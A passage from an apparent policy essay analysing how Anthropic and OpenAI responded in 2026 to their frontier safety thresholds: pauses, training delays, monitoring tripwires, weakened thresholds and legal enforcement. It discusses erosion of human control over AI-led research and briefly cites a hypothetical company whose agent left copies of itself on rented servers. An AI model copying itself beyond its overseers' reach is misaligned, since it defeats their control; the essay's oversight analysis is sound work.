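Zinner notes that in its November 10 filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had already completed one part of its plan on October 6, almost three months early, by building an automated system that outperformed its bug bounty participants at finding ways around the safeguards against biological weapons. The system is useful protection against misuse, but it does little to help staff understand or direct AI-led research.

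Anthropic has also said it was considering human approval of research decisions. This would be the most direct response to slow erosion of control, provided that people had time to understand what they were approving. If a manager at Marlow has an hour to approve 60 experiments, she has a minute for each. She might catch an obviously dangerous experiment, but she would have to rely on the system's descriptions of the rest. A useful rule would need to limit how many decisions AI could send to each person, or reserve human approval for the most important ones.

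Amodei (2026) announced the most concrete steps on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and would delay the start of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He argued for slowing AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to safety work such as alignment. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general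 release of new ones. It will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

These steps are substantial, but it is unclear how much the threshold contributed to them. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training "proactively" and not in response to an incident, and Anthropic's plan for the threshold does not include a delay. The company may well have acted because of the same evidence that led to the determination. If so, its executives chose to do more than the policy required, and they could choose differently next time.

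The steps also went further than Anthropic had led investors to expect. In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's first pauses came before it had declared any model Critical. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for tasks that could run code or reach the internet, then restored the work in stages under stricter controls. On August 7, after deciding it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it paused internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

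By August 18, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many tasks involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure computing environments. The company gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

OpenAI declared Astra Critical on September 1, after it had carried out much of its response to that threshold. It wrote that it had already delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protection against misuse and unauthorised actions. The same day, it said a broadly available version was coming soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

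This is a good argument for acting on "cannot rule out", because OpenAI would have lost more than three weeks by waiting for the firmer finding. The weakness is that the full requirements apply only once a company has made the determination, so until then it can choose how much to slow down.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for individual alerts that works more like a tripwire than any of its thresholds do. If a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With such a rule, Marlow could have stopped its agent's test long before eight in the morning, though it would still have had to deal with any copies on rented servers.

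The rule defaults to a pause when there is uncertainty, so nobody has to prove that the danger is real. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which gives OpenAI a reason to economise on it later. The rule is also not part of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to bring such safeguards together, but as of early December it had published no known replacement. Until it does, the rules that changed most after July are outside the document that defines what OpenAI must do at each threshold.

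### Can developers move a threshold as they approach it?

Critics can point to framework changes at all three companies. Google dropped its example of a doubled rate of progress and replaced its critical levels for instrumental reasoning with a lower tier. OpenAI had expected to rewrite its framework before a model reached Critical, but is doing so afterward. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research three times in the months before declaring that it had been met.

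Anthropic made its largest change in February. Its next threshold for AI research had been a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had promised that, if a model reached that threshold, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 replaced this threshold and the one above it with a single threshold, at which two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one year. The promise became a recommendation to the industry.

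Anthropic was getting closer to the old threshold, which carried a firm obligation, and removed that threshold before reaching it. Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February, and even in August none of the work was fully autonomous.

The July change narrowed the test in a way that matters for erosion of control. Anthropic explains that it did not want the threshold to count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but a company could become heavily dependent on AI just to maintain its usual pace without crossing it.

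Anthropic declared the threshold crossed four months after the last change, which is the strongest evidence against the suspicion that it was trying to avoid a declaration. METR's estimate was then slightly below a doubling, and Anthropic used the part of the definition that allows for expected progress. The earlier weakening of the consequences may have helped. Williams and Freund note Anthropic's concern that the old policy discouraged it from declaring thresholds crossed, because a declaration could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Milder consequences make it easier to declare a threshold crossed honestly, but they also reduce what the declaration achieves.

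#### The developers' reply

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the February rewrite of the policy, gives three reasons for it: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate opposed to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that one company would find very hard to put in place alone. The original thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended.

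This explains why a company would revise a threshold, but not why the revision should make it less demanding. Marlow could respond to an ambiguous result by treating the threshold as crossed until someone showed otherwise. Anthropic says it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but complained that its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Persuasion was also harder because, in Anthropic's view, policymakers had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first.

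Anthropic argues in its policy that one company's pause may not make the world safer, because less careful developers might take the lead and the company that paused might lose its ability to do safety research. It writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose Marlow's next model would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 3% risk. If Marlow pauses and nothing else changes, the total risk falls from about 4% to 3%. The pause would fail to reduce the total risk only if it added a full percentage point to the rival's risk, for example because the rival depended on safety research that Marlow can no longer fund. That could happen, but Marlow should have to give evidence for it, since every company in a race could make the same argument. Anthropic moves toward this by requiring its board and the Trust to approve arguments about marginal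 risk.

Anthropic wrote in February that some of the higher-level safeguards might prove impossible without collective action. It cited the research organisation RAND, which reported that security able to withstand the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until such security existed could have meant pausing for years, but Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause until achievable safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund also suggest less demanding unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys especially capable models.

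### What the law adds

No public body is known to have the power to declare that a model has crossed one of these company thresholds. The European Commission has the closest power, since it can designate a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. That designation brings the model under stricter rules, but it covers much more than loss of control or automated research. The Commission can also evaluate models and demand measures to reduce serious risks, so it could act without deciding whether a model had crossed a company's threshold.

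Under the EU Code of Practice, developers set their own risk levels and report to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. This might allow a court to consider whether a company had ignored a threshold it set for itself. New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to have a framework for managing severe risks.

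A company can also keep its legal commitments separate from its more ambitious ones. Anthropic addresses these laws mainly in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this amounts to one submission for the law and another "for real". An innocent explanation is that the laws define catastrophe differently from the company's policy and cover matters that the policy does not. But an official who wants to enforce the threshold that Anthropic declared met in November would first have to show that it is part of a document the law covers.

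Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that anyone has worked out how to write a requirement that companies can't satisfy on paper alone. He also thinks the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted so far lack the full employee access both companies promised.

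Anthropic's policy says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Under that arrangement, Marlow's executives could still present their evidence and explain why they thought a threshold had not been crossed, but they would no longer decide whether the explanation was adequate.
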